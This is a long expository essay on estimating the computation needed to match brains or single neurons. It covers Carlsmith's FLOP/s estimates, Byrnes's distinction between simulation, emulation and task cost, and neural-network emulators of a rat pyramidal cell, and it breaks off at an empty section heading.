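# Inferring computational cost and function from the structure of brains and neural networks

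## Structure, function and the cost of a computation

Researchers often try to infer from the structure of a brain or artificial neural network what it computes and how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same. They count the neurons in a piece of tissue, trace the wiring between them, or count the adjustable numbers in a trained network. Neuroscientists use such inferences to choose how much detail to put in a model, engineers to shrink networks, and forecasters to compare computers with brains. The answers differ widely. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the human brain. Answers vary partly because much about the brain is unknown and partly because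 people use the same terms for different questions.

### Neurons and the cortex

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and a similar number of other cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of branches (the dendrites) that receives most of the incoming signals, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end, and each of its branches meets another cell at a synapse, usually across a narrow gap from one of that cell's dendrites. Most estimates put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain.

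Pumps in the neuron's outer membrane maintain a voltage difference between inside and outside of about −70 millivolts at rest. If incoming signals push the voltage up to around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage briefly shoots up in a pulse called a spike. The spike travels down the axon, and at a synapse it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap and slightly raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Modellers usually represent the size of this change with one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of the two cells, and these changes are a large part of how brains learn.

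The simplest models, called point neurons, leave out the dendrites. In these models, every input goes straight to the cell body, where the inputs add up until they cross the threshold. But real dendrites have their own channels. Inputs that arrive together on one branch can have a joint effect quite different from their sum, and some branches produce local spikes that may never reach the cell body. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model when a neuron fires.

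Most of the cortex, the folded sheet on the outside of the brain, has six layers, numbered from the surface inward. Layer 4 receives much of the input that comes from the senses through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Layers 2 and 3 mostly send signals to other parts of the cortex, while layers 5 and 6 send many of their signals to structures below the cortex. The large pyramidal cells of layer 5, which are often modelled in detail, each have a long dendrite that runs through the layers above almost to the surface, so a single cell can receive signals at several depths.

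### Artificial networks and the FLOP

An artificial neural network is a calculation that borrows some of this vocabulary. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple non-linear rule. A common rule, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Engineers arrange the units in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A layer here is therefore a stage in the calculation, not a depth in the cortex. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them through many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors on examples. A layer of 100 units that each take 1,000 inputs has 100,100 parameters.

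Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. In the layer just described, each unit performs 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, so the layer uses 200,000 FLOPs every time it runs, not counting the non-linear rule. If it runs a hundred times a second, it uses 20 million FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). A FLOP/s figure for a brain describes a computer that could do the work of its neurons, and does not imply that neurons do floating-point arithmetic.

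A computer can also run short of memory or bandwidth, not just FLOPs. According to Carlsmith, when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, the machine could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so the program did extra arithmetic to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. A giant table of precomputed answers would do the opposite, using a lot of memory and hardly any arithmetic. Carlsmith therefore assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, though not absurdly more than that. Figures in FLOP/s make little sense without some such assumption.

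### Three costs

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives an example that separates most of the questions people confuse. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate the chip inside a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated chip multiply them. The simulation will be slower by orders of magnitude, because it has to track how thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors affect one another over time.

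A device's simulation cost is the arithmetic needed to model the behavior of its physical parts. Its task cost is the arithmetic needed to do the job it does for its owner by the best available method, which is tiny for a calculator. The emulation cost lies between the two and is the arithmetic needed to reproduce the device's input-output mapping to a stated accuracy, by any method. A calculator emulator would accept the same key presses and show the same digits, including the rounding in the last place and the error message when a number is too long, without representing the transistors.

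A faithful simulation is one way to emulate a device, so the emulation cost cannot exceed the simulation cost. Emulating the device is one way to perform its task, so the task cost cannot exceed the emulation cost, provided the emulation is accurate enough for the task. The simulation cost also depends on what one counts as a part. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 figures Carlsmith reports, estimated that a model of the human brain would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if it followed populations of neurons and 10⁴³ FLOP/s if it followed the random behaviour of single molecules.

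Nicholas Carlini's *Gate-level emulation of an Intel 4004 in 4004 bytes of C* (2025) describes a program close to Byrnes's slow option. The Intel 4004 was an early microprocessor that Intel developed for a Busicom desk calculator. Carlini's program runs the calculator's original software by simulating a circuit of about 200,000 logic gates, one gate at a time. Adding two numbers takes roughly a minute, compared with one second on the original machine.

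That minute is the running time of one method on one circuit, and other gate-by-gate simulations could take more or less time. The program emulates the 4004 by simulating a different circuit, which Carlini designed to keep the source code short. Its registers are twelve bits wide, although the 4004 works on four bits at a time, because uniform patterns compress better. The program recomputes only the gates whose inputs have just changed, which makes it 100 to 500 times faster than recomputing every gate at every step, with the same circuit and the same answers. Somebody may still find a better method.

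The accuracy required changes how much computation is needed just as much. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, generally ran at about 3 megahertz. Byrnes recounts a 2011 *Ars Technica* article about a programmer who set out to emulate it perfectly and struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, which has a clock speed a thousand times higher. In the 1990s, people had played the same games through rougher emulators on 25-megahertz machines. Those emulators generally needed patches for particular games and did not always match the console pixel for pixel, but nobody would have doubted that it was the same game. The 3-gigahertz computer's clock speed is 120 times that of the 25-megahertz machines, and the difference in arithmetic speed is even larger because a modern processor does more in each cycle. The same article describes a program that simulates every transistor of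 very old games. On the fastest computer of the day, it could not run *Pong*, from 1972, in real time.

Even the 3-gigahertz figure overstates what high accuracy requires. According to mGBA (2017), a project that develops a different emulator, much of the slowness came from the programmer's choice to keep the code readable instead of making it fast.

Playing the games shows whether an emulation of a games console is accurate enough. No such test exists for neurons in most of the brain. Eve Marder, who studies small circuits in crustaceans, told Carlsmith that one has to know what a circuit is doing to know which details matter, and that for most circuits nobody does. Any estimate of the compute needed to emulate a neuron therefore depends on someone's choice of error measure and test inputs, and that choice can shift the estimate by orders of magnitude.

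Byrnes makes a similar point about the transistor. In a digital chip, a transistor serves as a switch, and the rest of the chip uses only whether it is on or off. A first approximation of the same transistor's electrical behaviour takes three equations with 22 parameters. Most of that behaviour does not matter in a digital chip, but much of it would in an analogue amplifier, where the output must follow a smoothly varying input.

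All these examples share a weakness, which is that engineers designed the devices. Digital electronics works because people took great trouble to hide messy physics behind clean states, and nobody did that for neurons. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter raised a similar objection with Carlsmith, arguing that evolution works by adding complexity and that there are good reasons for the complexity it has added. Two other experts Carlsmith consulted drew the opposite conclusion from evolution. They argued that early neurons probably did something very simple, that evolution tends to tweak and recombine old parts, and that neurons in the human brain do not look very different from those in much simpler animals. I don't expect either argument to settle much. The calculator and console examples show that simulating a structure can take vastly more computation than replacing it with something that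 does the same job, but whether this is true of neurons is a question for experiment.

### Senses of "function"

"Function", like "cost", has several meanings. Sometimes it means the mapping from inputs to outputs, such as which output spikes the input spikes produce. Sometimes it means the contribution a part makes to a larger system, as when a physiologist says that the function of the heart is to circulate blood. Sometimes it means the effect that led evolution, a designer or a training procedure to keep the part.

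The mapping that a patch of cortex computes is a relation between patterns of spikes, and it holds however the rest of the brain uses the output. A patch that helps a programmer write code during the day may, with much the same mapping, help them follow a conversation in the evening. Selection did not favour the patch for either use in particular, and certainly not for programming, since, as Byrnes notes, evolution barely shaped the human brain for writing code or inventing technology. A complete record of the patch's mapping would therefore not show what it contributes, and a complete account of why it evolved would not reveal its mapping.

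The cost of emulating a structure depends on the mapping it computes, and the cost of doing its task depends on what it contributes to the larger system. What the structure was selected for determines neither cost, but it bears on how well the structure suits its present job. Byrnes expects that the brain's architecture is far from the best one for doing science, because humans have evolved so little since science began, and counts this as a reason to think that a computer could do the work with less computation. In an artificial network, too, what training favoured at an early stage can differ from what the finished network uses.

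### Enough and needed

Here, an upper limit is an amount of computation shown to be enough for a job, and a lower limit is an amount shown to be required. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is required. One working example proves that the amount it uses is enough, but proving that a smaller amount would fail means ruling out every other method, including those nobody has thought of.

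Carlsmith compares the problem to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river and has one old bridge to look at. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, the minimum needed is at most 100,000, but the builder can't tell from the old bridge how much lower it might be. If the old bridge is steel, the builder can still work out how many bricks would do what a given amount of steel does. But nobody can say how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to without specifying what the bricks have to do, and Carlsmith thinks that talk of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain has the same defect.

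There may be exceptions. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the brain's total computation is close to the minimum those tasks require. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, which would be hard to test because it is about all possible methods.

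Because lower limits are so scarce, conclusions depend heavily on the default assumption. Some of the experts Carlsmith spoke to started from simple neuron models and asked for strong reasons to add anything, while others started from the full biophysics and asked for strong reasons to leave anything out. Two people with these different defaults can read the same experiments and each reasonably conclude that the other has not made the case.

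Another mistake is to conclude that a neuron is as powerful as the large artificial network researchers need to predict when it will fire. Carlsmith's counterexample is a hurricane, which forecasters need a supercomputer to predict but which cannot do a supercomputer's other work, such as calculating a payroll. Predicting a system requires reproducing only the one mapping it happens to have, whereas computing with it requires being able to set it up for other mappings and read out the answers, which is a much stronger property. The computation needed for prediction also includes whatever it takes to express one kind of physics in the operations of another, and this can be large even when the system being predicted does nothing useful. To support the stronger conclusion about neurons, researchers would have to show a neuron doing the network's kind of work, such as sorting images of handwritten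 digits. The hurricane example removes one argument that neurons are powerful, but it does not show that they are weak.

Inferring computation from structure has a natural order. The investigator first specifies the device, the inputs and the type of cost, then finds an upper limit on that cost by building an emulator that reproduces the device's input-output mapping and making the emulator as small as possible. The next steps are to test the emulator on realistic inputs and to ask what purpose, if any, the leftover structure serves. The investigator then looks for a lower limit, and only after that uses the result in an estimate or an explanation.

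## Emulating a single neuron to find an upper limit on its computation

A pyramidal neuron is a good first subject for this procedure because its inputs and output are both spikes and a computer can simulate the cell in detail. Experimenters cannot yet control thousands of inputs to a living neuron at once, so researchers usually emulate a model of the cell instead. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) fed random spikes to a model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell and trained artificial networks to reproduce its responses. Any network that succeeds sets an upper limit on the computation needed to emulate the modelled cell. Their network had about 10 million parameters, and three years later another group matched its performance with a network of 5,329 parameters.

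### How dendrites combine inputs

A branch without voltage-sensitive channels works like a leaky cable. Current that enters at a synapse spreads along the branch, some of it escapes through the membrane, and the voltage change that reaches the cell body is smaller and slower than the one at the synapse. Wilfrid Rall worked out the mathematics from 1959 onwards. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud et al., 2025) explains that, as a result, distant parts of the dendritic tree are partly isolated from one another and can act as semi-independent compartments.

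In such a passive tree, the effects of inputs on distant branches add up almost exactly, but inputs close together produce less than the sum of their separate effects. The current through an open synapse is proportional to the difference between the local voltage and a fixed reversal voltage, which is about 0 millivolts for excitatory synapses. At the resting voltage of −70 millivolts, the difference is 70 millivolts. If a neighbouring synapse has already raised the local voltage to −40 millivolts, the difference is only 40 millivolts, and the same open channels pass 43% less current.

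NMDA receptors reverse this effect. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex have two main kinds of receptor for the same chemical signal. AMPA receptors open at any voltage and close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors stay open for tens of milliseconds, but magnesium ions plug most of them when the cell is at rest, and a higher local voltage drives the magnesium out. In a standard formula, with the steepness that Beniaguev and colleagues used, the unplugged fraction at a voltage of V millivolts is

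1 / (1 + e^(−0.08V) / 3.57).

This gives 1.3% of receptors unplugged at −70 millivolts and 12.7% at −40. The gap to the reversal voltage shrinks from 70 to 40 millivolts, but the current still grows more than fivefold, from a relative value of 0.013 × 70 = 0.9 to 0.127 × 40 = 5.1. More current raises the voltage further, which unplugs more receptors. If enough neighbouring synapses are active, this feedback grows into a local NMDA spike. A synapse's effect therefore depends on how active its neighbours were in the last few tens of milliseconds.

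Calcium channels can also produce spikes in dendrites. In layer 5 pyramidal cells, strong input near the upper fork of the long apical dendrite, which extends towards the surface, can trigger a large, prolonged calcium spike. Shapira and colleagues describe 2020 recordings from human tissue in which Albert Gidon and colleagues found a more unusual kind in layers 2 and 3. These calcium spikes are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold, and they shrink when the input is stronger. In a model with this property, the dendrite responded to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, an operation called exclusive or (XOR). A point neuron cannot do this with two excitatory inputs, because if either input alone passes the threshold, both together do too.

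### A network trained to copy a rat cell

Beniaguev and colleagues began with a neuron whose rule they already knew, an integrate-and-fire neuron, which is a point neuron whose running total of input gradually leaks away. They simulated one with 100 synapses for 5,000 seconds. An artificial network with a single unit between input and output predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly from the previous 80 milliseconds of input spikes. The network's weights faded with the age of the input at the same rate as the neuron's leak, so training had recovered the rule that generated the data.

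They then simulated the layer 5 cell with a model that Etay Hay and colleagues had built in 2011. The model splits the dendritic tree into 639 pieces, each with up to a dozen kinds of ion channel. Beniaguev and colleagues put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every piece, for a total of 1,278 synapses. Each synapse received random spikes at a rate that drifted during each six-second simulation, sometimes within tens of milliseconds and sometimes over a full second. At its highest, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. The cell fired about once per second on average.

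For each millisecond, a network had to output the probability of a spike and the voltage at the cell body. The main score for spikes was the AUC (the area under a curve of hits against false alarms), which equals the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

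An AUC close to 1 is less impressive than it sounds because spikes are so rare. Only about one millisecond in every 1,000 contains a spike. The researchers set the network's threshold so that it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of the empty milliseconds, or about two false alarms for every real spike. However, they point out that a network that predicted every spike exactly one millisecond late would score no hits but still be a very good copy of the neuron. They therefore also checked how closely the predicted and real spikes lined up in time.

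Fully connected networks, which take in the whole recent window of input at once, fitted poorly at every depth and width tried. A temporal convolutional network did better. Each of its units takes input from a short stretch of the layer below and applies the same weights at every time step, so units in higher layers cover longer stretches of time. With seven layers of 128 units, the network reached an AUC of 0.9911 and accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. It also ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it copied. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and reports that the network also did well on inputs far outside its training data.

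To find the source of the difficulty, they removed the NMDA conductance from the model and raised the input rates until the cell again fired once a second. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 units then reached 0.9913. A network of the same kind and size had reached only 0.9769 on the intact model, which means it made about 2.7 times as many ranking errors (0.0231 against 0.0087).

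Even without NMDA receptors, the cell was not a point neuron, since the single-unit network that had copied the integrate-and-fire neuron could not copy it. In the network that did copy the cell without NMDA receptors, the weights for synapses on the apical tuft (the uppermost branches) were close to zero, although the simulated cell still produced occasional calcium spikes. Much of the dendritic tree had stopped influencing the output, which may partly explain why a smaller network could copy the cell.

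A network with only four hidden units reproduced the effect of one mouse neuron branch on the cell body, even though the branch's nine synapses had NMDA receptors. One of the units responded most to inputs that arrived in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The network had trained only on random spikes, but when the researchers activated the nine synapses one after another in various orders, its predictions of the peak voltage correlated at 0.99 with the true values. The correlation was 0.86 for a hand-made index of direction from an earlier study.

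Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network "an upper bound of the true computational complexity" of a cortical neuron, because their training might have missed a much smaller network and they tried only two families of network. The experiment therefore does not show that the neuron needs seven layers. They also conclude that a cortical neuron is a "deep" processing unit and that networks of such neurons may be more powerful than their wiring suggests, but their result supports only the upper bound.

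### Shrinking the emulator

A convolutional network has no memory, so every millisecond it recomputes its output from the raw spikes of the recent past. Each unit in its first layer therefore needs a separate weight for every input channel at every millisecond of the window. The one-layer network that scored 0.9769 had 1,278 input channels, a 43-millisecond window and 128 units, which required about 7 million weights (1,278 × 43 × 128). Most of the seven-layer network's 10 million parameters probably served the same purpose. A neuron does not need a record of past spikes because their effects persist in its voltage and in the state of its ion channels.

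Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed an emulator around this idea and trained it on the same data. It does four things in each simulated millisecond:

1. It updates a trace for each of the 1,278 inputs, which jumps when a spike arrives and decays over about 5 milliseconds.
2. A small network with one hidden layer reads all the traces, together with the current values of some 20 memory units, and calculates a change for each memory unit.
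3. Each memory unit keeps a fixed fraction of its old value and adds its share of the change. The fraction is e^(−1/τ), where τ is the unit's timescale in milliseconds, so a unit with a timescale of 25 milliseconds keeps 96% of its value at each step.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

This model, the ELM neuron, reached the target AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 parameters. Nearly all of them are the weights from the inputs to the hidden layer, since 1,278 × 40 is 51,120. An LSTM, a general-purpose recurrent network from 1997 that also carries memory forward, needed 266,000. Switching to a standard network with memory therefore cut the parameter count almost fortyfold without using any knowledge of neurons.

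The next reduction used the cell's anatomy. In the data, neighbouring input channels usually belong to neighbouring synapses on the same branch. Spieler and colleagues grouped the channels into 45 overlapping virtual branches, multiplied each input by a learned weight, and added up the inputs on each branch. The hidden layer then received 45 branch totals instead of 1,278 traces. This version, called Branch-ELM, passed the same AUC with 8,104 parameters, and a smaller one scored 0.9915 with 5,329. Performance fell when the researchers scrambled the order of the inputs so that the virtual branches no longer matched real ones. Branch-ELM needs fewer parameters because its design includes the branch structure, which the earlier networks had to learn from examples.

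If each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per simulated millisecond, the convolutional network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, the ELM neuron about 10⁸ and the smallest Branch-ELM about 10⁷. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons in a brain raises further problems, which are better discussed with whole-brain estimates.

Spieler and colleagues also removed parts of the ELM neuron to see which ones it needed. It needed between 10 and 20 memory units to predict accurately, many more than the one or two variables in most simple neuron models. Timescales of around 25 milliseconds, typical of the leak of a cortical cell's membrane, mattered most, though longer ones could partly replace them. Removing the hidden layer, so that inputs changed the memory only through weighted sums, reduced accuracy substantially. With one memory unit and no hidden layer, the AUC was 0.9255.

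These tests come closest in this work to setting a lower limit, but they apply only to emulators of this design. Another kind of emulator might combine the same information in fewer variables, just as the ELM neuron did not need the convolutional network's seven layers. The memory units and the non-linear step also don't correspond to particular parts of the cell, and Spieler and colleagues say that their model cannot explain the neuron's mechanisms.

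### Two-layer neurons and smaller trees

In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and tested how well a simple formula predicted its firing rate. In the formula, each thin branch adds up its inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. The cell body adds up the branches' outputs and converts the sum into a firing rate. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes the branches as the hidden layer of a small artificial network and the cell body as its output. This two-layer formula explained 94% of the variance in the firing rate, compared with 82% for a one-layer formula that ignored the branches.

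The dendrites' apparent importance depends on the measure. Adding branches to a formula without them raised the explained variance from 82% to 94%, which cut the unexplained variance by two thirds. The task was also much easier than the one Beniaguev and colleagues set, because Poirazi's group predicted the average firing rate rather than the timing of each spike to the millisecond. A two-layer network can be an adequate emulator if the rest of the brain uses only firing rates, but not if it uses precise spike timing.

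Poirazi's formula and Branch-ELM both treat the branch as a useful unit. Poirazi's formula applies a separate non-linear curve to each branch and then adds the results, while Branch-ELM adds the inputs on each branch and then mixes the branches in a non-linear hidden layer. When Spieler and colleagues gave each virtual branch a fixed non-linear curve, accuracy fell slightly. This suggests that knowing which synapses share a branch saves more than knowing the curve. It does not show that real branches are linear, since the hidden layer can apply a non-linear curve to each branch's total as well as mix it with others.

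Other methods keep the physics but simplify the tree. Rall showed that a passive dendritic tree, seen from the cell body, is mathematically equivalent to a single cable of varying width. At each electrical distance, the cable's diameter raised to the power 3/2 equals the sum of the branch diameters, each raised to the power 3/2. Two branches 1 micrometre across become one cable about 1.6 micrometres across. Shapira and colleagues describe how a model with only a cell body and two cylinders can explain why signals travel about 30% faster along human apical dendrites than along those of rats. The large basal dendrites around the human cell body draw off current, which speeds up the voltage change.

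The drawback is that branches at the same distance merge. Two synapses on separate branches, which would barely affect each other in the real cell, become neighbours on the cable, where their NMDA currents can reinforce each other. Later methods try to limit this problem. One of them, Neuron_Reduce (Amsalem et al., 2020), replaces each main dendrite with its own cylinder and places every synapse and channel where it has the right electrical effect on the cell body. It sped up simulations by a factor of 40 to 250 while keeping the cell's voltage close to the original. A trained network can give a larger speedup, because simulating the reduced cell still requires solving equations for its channels at every time step.

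### Scoring a neuron by how badly a network copies it

Beniaguev and colleagues suggested that the size of the network needed to copy a neuron could serve as an index of the neuron's computational power. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2025), in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, kept the network the same size and measured how badly it did. They trained a convolutional network with three layers of 128 units on each of 24 cell models, 12 from rats and 12 from humans. They called the score the Functional Complexity Index, or FCI, and published the work in the journal *PNAS* in 2026:

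FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9)).

The denominator is log₁₀(100), or 2, so an AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0 and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. For a rat cell from layer 2, the AUC was 0.9976, so the index is log₁₀(1000 × 0.0024) / 2 = 0.19. For a human cell from layers 2 and 3, the AUC was 0.9928, so the index is log₁₀(1000 × 0.0072) / 2 = 0.43. The human cell's index is more than twice the rat cell's, but their AUCs differ by less than half a percentage point.

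*FCI neuron TCNs*, the data page that Aizenbud's group released with the paper, lists the score of every training run. Scores range from 0.188 to 0.251 for rat cells (average 0.224) and from 0.315 to 0.429 for human cells (average 0.380). Converted back to ranking errors, these averages mean that the network made about twice as many errors on a typical human cell as on a typical rat cell.

Each published figure is the lowest of three runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Taking the lowest is reasonable, because a worse run means only that training went less well. But the runs vary a lot. For one rat cell in layer 5, they gave 0.251, 0.270 and 0.315, a spread as wide as that across all 12 rat cells. That cell's worst run scored the same as the best run for the simplest human cell. Some networks were also still improving when training stopped at 500,000 steps. The difference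 between species looks reliable within these models, but finer comparisons do not. The preprint reports that rat cells in layer 5 are more complex than those in layers 2 and 3 (p = 0.048), but noise of this size could easily reverse that result.

Two properties of the human models account for most of the gap. Human dendrites are larger, and total dendritic area alone explained 74% of the variation in the index. The modeled human synapses also have stronger conductances and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. When the researchers gave every cell rat synapses, human cells still scored higher, but the gap was much smaller. Some of the 74% is therefore probably due to synapses, because the larger cells also had human synapses. The figures for those synapses are open to dispute, since Shapira and colleagues, who include several of the same people, note that it remains uncertain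 whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes. The models also leave all voltage-sensitive channels out of the dendrites, so calcium spikes do not affect the scores.

Aizenbud and colleagues make a reasonable case for their index. Neuroscientists had no common scale for comparing the input-output behaviour of different cells. A fixed network gives a graded score, whereas counting the layers a cell needs gives only whole numbers. The index also tests the complete path from synapses to spikes. It is consistent with the earlier work, since a cell with a high score generally needs a deeper network to copy it. The researchers acknowledge that the values depend on the network chosen, because a very powerful network would hide real differences and a weak one would exaggerate them. When they tried networks of two and seven layers on a subset of cells, the ranking stayed almost the same.

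But all those networks were convolutional, and results with the ELM neuron show that convolutional networks are poorly suited to this kind of cell. The index may partly measure how much harder a neuron is to emulate without memory. Repeating the ranking with an ELM neuron of fixed size would test this and take fairly little compute.

The larger problem is that a cell can be hard to copy without doing anything useful. No network could predict a neuron that ignored its inputs and fired at random, so its AUC would be 0.5 and its index would be log₁₀(500) / 2, or 1.35, far above that of any human cell. Like Carlsmith's hurricane, it would be hard to predict but useless as a computer. The index measures how hard it is for a particular network to predict a cell's output from its inputs, not whether the rest of the brain uses the relationship between them. A Hebrew University press release, *The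 Secret of Human Intelligence*, suggests that the study could inspire AI systems built from more powerful units. That may be worth trying, but the study did not test any cell on a task.

Another index tries to count something closer to a neuron's working parts. In *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2018) estimated how many NMDA spikes a cell could produce at the same time without the spikes interfering with one another. Shapira and colleagues give the counts as about 25 for a human cell in layers 2 and 3 and 14 for its rat counterpart. Eyal's group calls its count a lower bound on the number of non-linear subunits, because spikes at different times could use more branches. It is not a lower bound on the arithmetic an emulator needs. Both indices rank the human cell above the rat cell, but they rest on similar models of human synapses, so their agreement is weaker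 evidence than it seems.

To test for useful computation, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed using their network to teach a simulated neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Spieler and colleagues trained ELM neurons directly on standard tests for artificial networks. In one test, called Pathfinder, the model must decide whether a path connects two dots in an image, which it receives as a long string of pixels. An ELM neuron with 150 memory units got about 72% right, where guessing would get 50%. With 25 units, slightly more than the 20 that suffice to copy the rat cell, it got 63%, and with 10 it got 57%. The better results come from models much larger than the one that emulates the rat cell, and from a training method that real neurons are unlikely to use. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions from these results about what a single cell can learn.

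### Signs that the limit is loose

We can put some trust in an upper limit as an estimate of the computation a neuron actually requires once several people have tried different designs and failed to lower it. The limit for the rat cell has not reached that point, because changing the architecture cut the number of parameters almost 2,000-fold for the same cell, data and target score. Spieler and colleagues suggest that further work should look for the least non-linearity the cell requires.

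In the plain ELM neuron, more than 95% of the parameters connect individual synapses to the hidden layer. Much of what they encode is which synapses are neighbours, and anatomical data could have provided that. If most of an emulator's parameters encode known facts about the device or translate one format into another, the emulator's size is probably a poor guide to what the device computes.

The computation needed to emulate a neuron depends as much on the accuracy required as on the network's design. The figures below are for the intact rat cell and come from Beniaguev et al. and Spieler et al. The size of the one-layer network follows from its number of inputs, the length of its time window and its number of units.

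| Emulator | Parameters | AUC for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| ELM neuron, one memory unit, no hidden layer | 1,286 | 0.926 |
| Fully connected network, one hidden layer | about 7 million | 0.977 |
| Convolutional network, seven layers | about 10 million | 0.991 |
| Branch-ELM, 15 memory units | 5,329 | 0.992 |

With a good architecture, raising the score from 0.912 to 0.992 takes only about four times as many parameters and cuts ranking errors tenfold. Dendrites clearly matter for predicting this cell, and emulating them takes far fewer parameters than the first networks suggested. The 2020 designs needed over a thousand times more parameters to score 0.977 than Branch-ELM needs to score higher, so a parameter count means very little without the architecture and accuracy.

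The target AUC of 0.991 is also arbitrary. Spieler and colleagues took it from the earlier work, where it was about the best score the convolutional network had reached, and not from what downstream neurons can detect. The brain might need only a lower standard, in which case the true cost is closer to that of a point neuron, or it might need a higher one. Because spikes are rare, a model that would be useless in practice can have a high AUC. Spieler and colleagues suspect that their fitted point neurons never reached their own firing threshold, yet those models scored 0.91. Two emulators with similar AUCs can also differ noticeably in how many real spikes they catch at a low false alarm rate, so an emulator that is large enough by one measure may be too small by the other.

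Spieler and colleagues found that scores levelled off as their models grew, so further gains in accuracy may be impossible. They suspect that some of the remaining error comes from uncertainty in the data itself, because the detailed neuron model can behave chaotically, with tiny differences in its state leading to different spikes. Real neurons are noisier still, and an emulator shouldn't have to reproduce spikes that the cell itself would not repeat given the same input. A better standard would come from recordings of how neurons fire in living animals.

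All these emulators also copy a cell that does not learn. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that learning changes only the strengths of the input synapses, while the rest of the network stays fixed because it represents the cell's physics. An emulator that also reproduced learning would have to track every synapse and update its strength, and none of the figures above include that computation.

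## Testing simple neuron models on realistic activity

The emulators of the rat cell learned to copy its responses to random spikes scattered over the whole dendritic tree. Nobody knows how closely such spikes resemble the input the cell would get in a living rat. A dendrite may respond in a remarkable way to a stimulus that an experimenter designs but rarely or never receive that stimulus in the brain. An emulator of a working brain only has to reproduce how neurons respond to the inputs they actually receive.

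### The XOR response in human neurons

One striking reported ability of single neurons is the XOR-like response of human cells in cortical layers 2 and 3. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded the underlying calcium spikes, which shrink as input gets stronger, in human brain tissue outside the body. But they demonstrated XOR itself in a computer model built to match the recordings. Shapira and colleagues explain that in this model the apical dendrite computes XOR, the cell body fires if any of its inputs is active, and the basal and tuft branches respond only to inputs that arrive together.

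The model represents the shrinkage with a multiplier on the calcium current. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, reuse it in the form

K = e^(−(V + 36) / 11.7),

where V is the dendrite's voltage in millivolts when the calcium spike begins. A spike that begins at the threshold of −36 millivolts gets the full current. If other inputs have already pushed the dendrite up to −20 millivolts, the spike gets about a quarter of it.

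Li and colleagues tested whether a model human neuron could still compute XOR when its inputs were two groups of excitatory synapses, with each synapse firing at random times. Either group alone made the cell body spike, but both together held the voltage too high for the cell to fire new spikes, a state called depolarisation block. This pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs in every condition they repeated, and the distance between synapses made little difference. But when all the synapses in a group fired at the same instant, XOR failed because the voltage fell too quickly for the block to form.

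The response therefore tolerates random timing but needs strong, sustained input. At lower firing rates, more synapses are needed to trigger it, and Li and colleagues describe their highest rate, 40 spikes per second at every synapse, as stronger than typical background activity. Their model also has no inhibitory synapses, and they say that only experiments on real neurons can settle whether the full response occurs naturally. Matthew Larkum, who worked on the 2020 recordings, similarly said in an announcement by ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, that information was still missing about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

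### Dendrites in living animals

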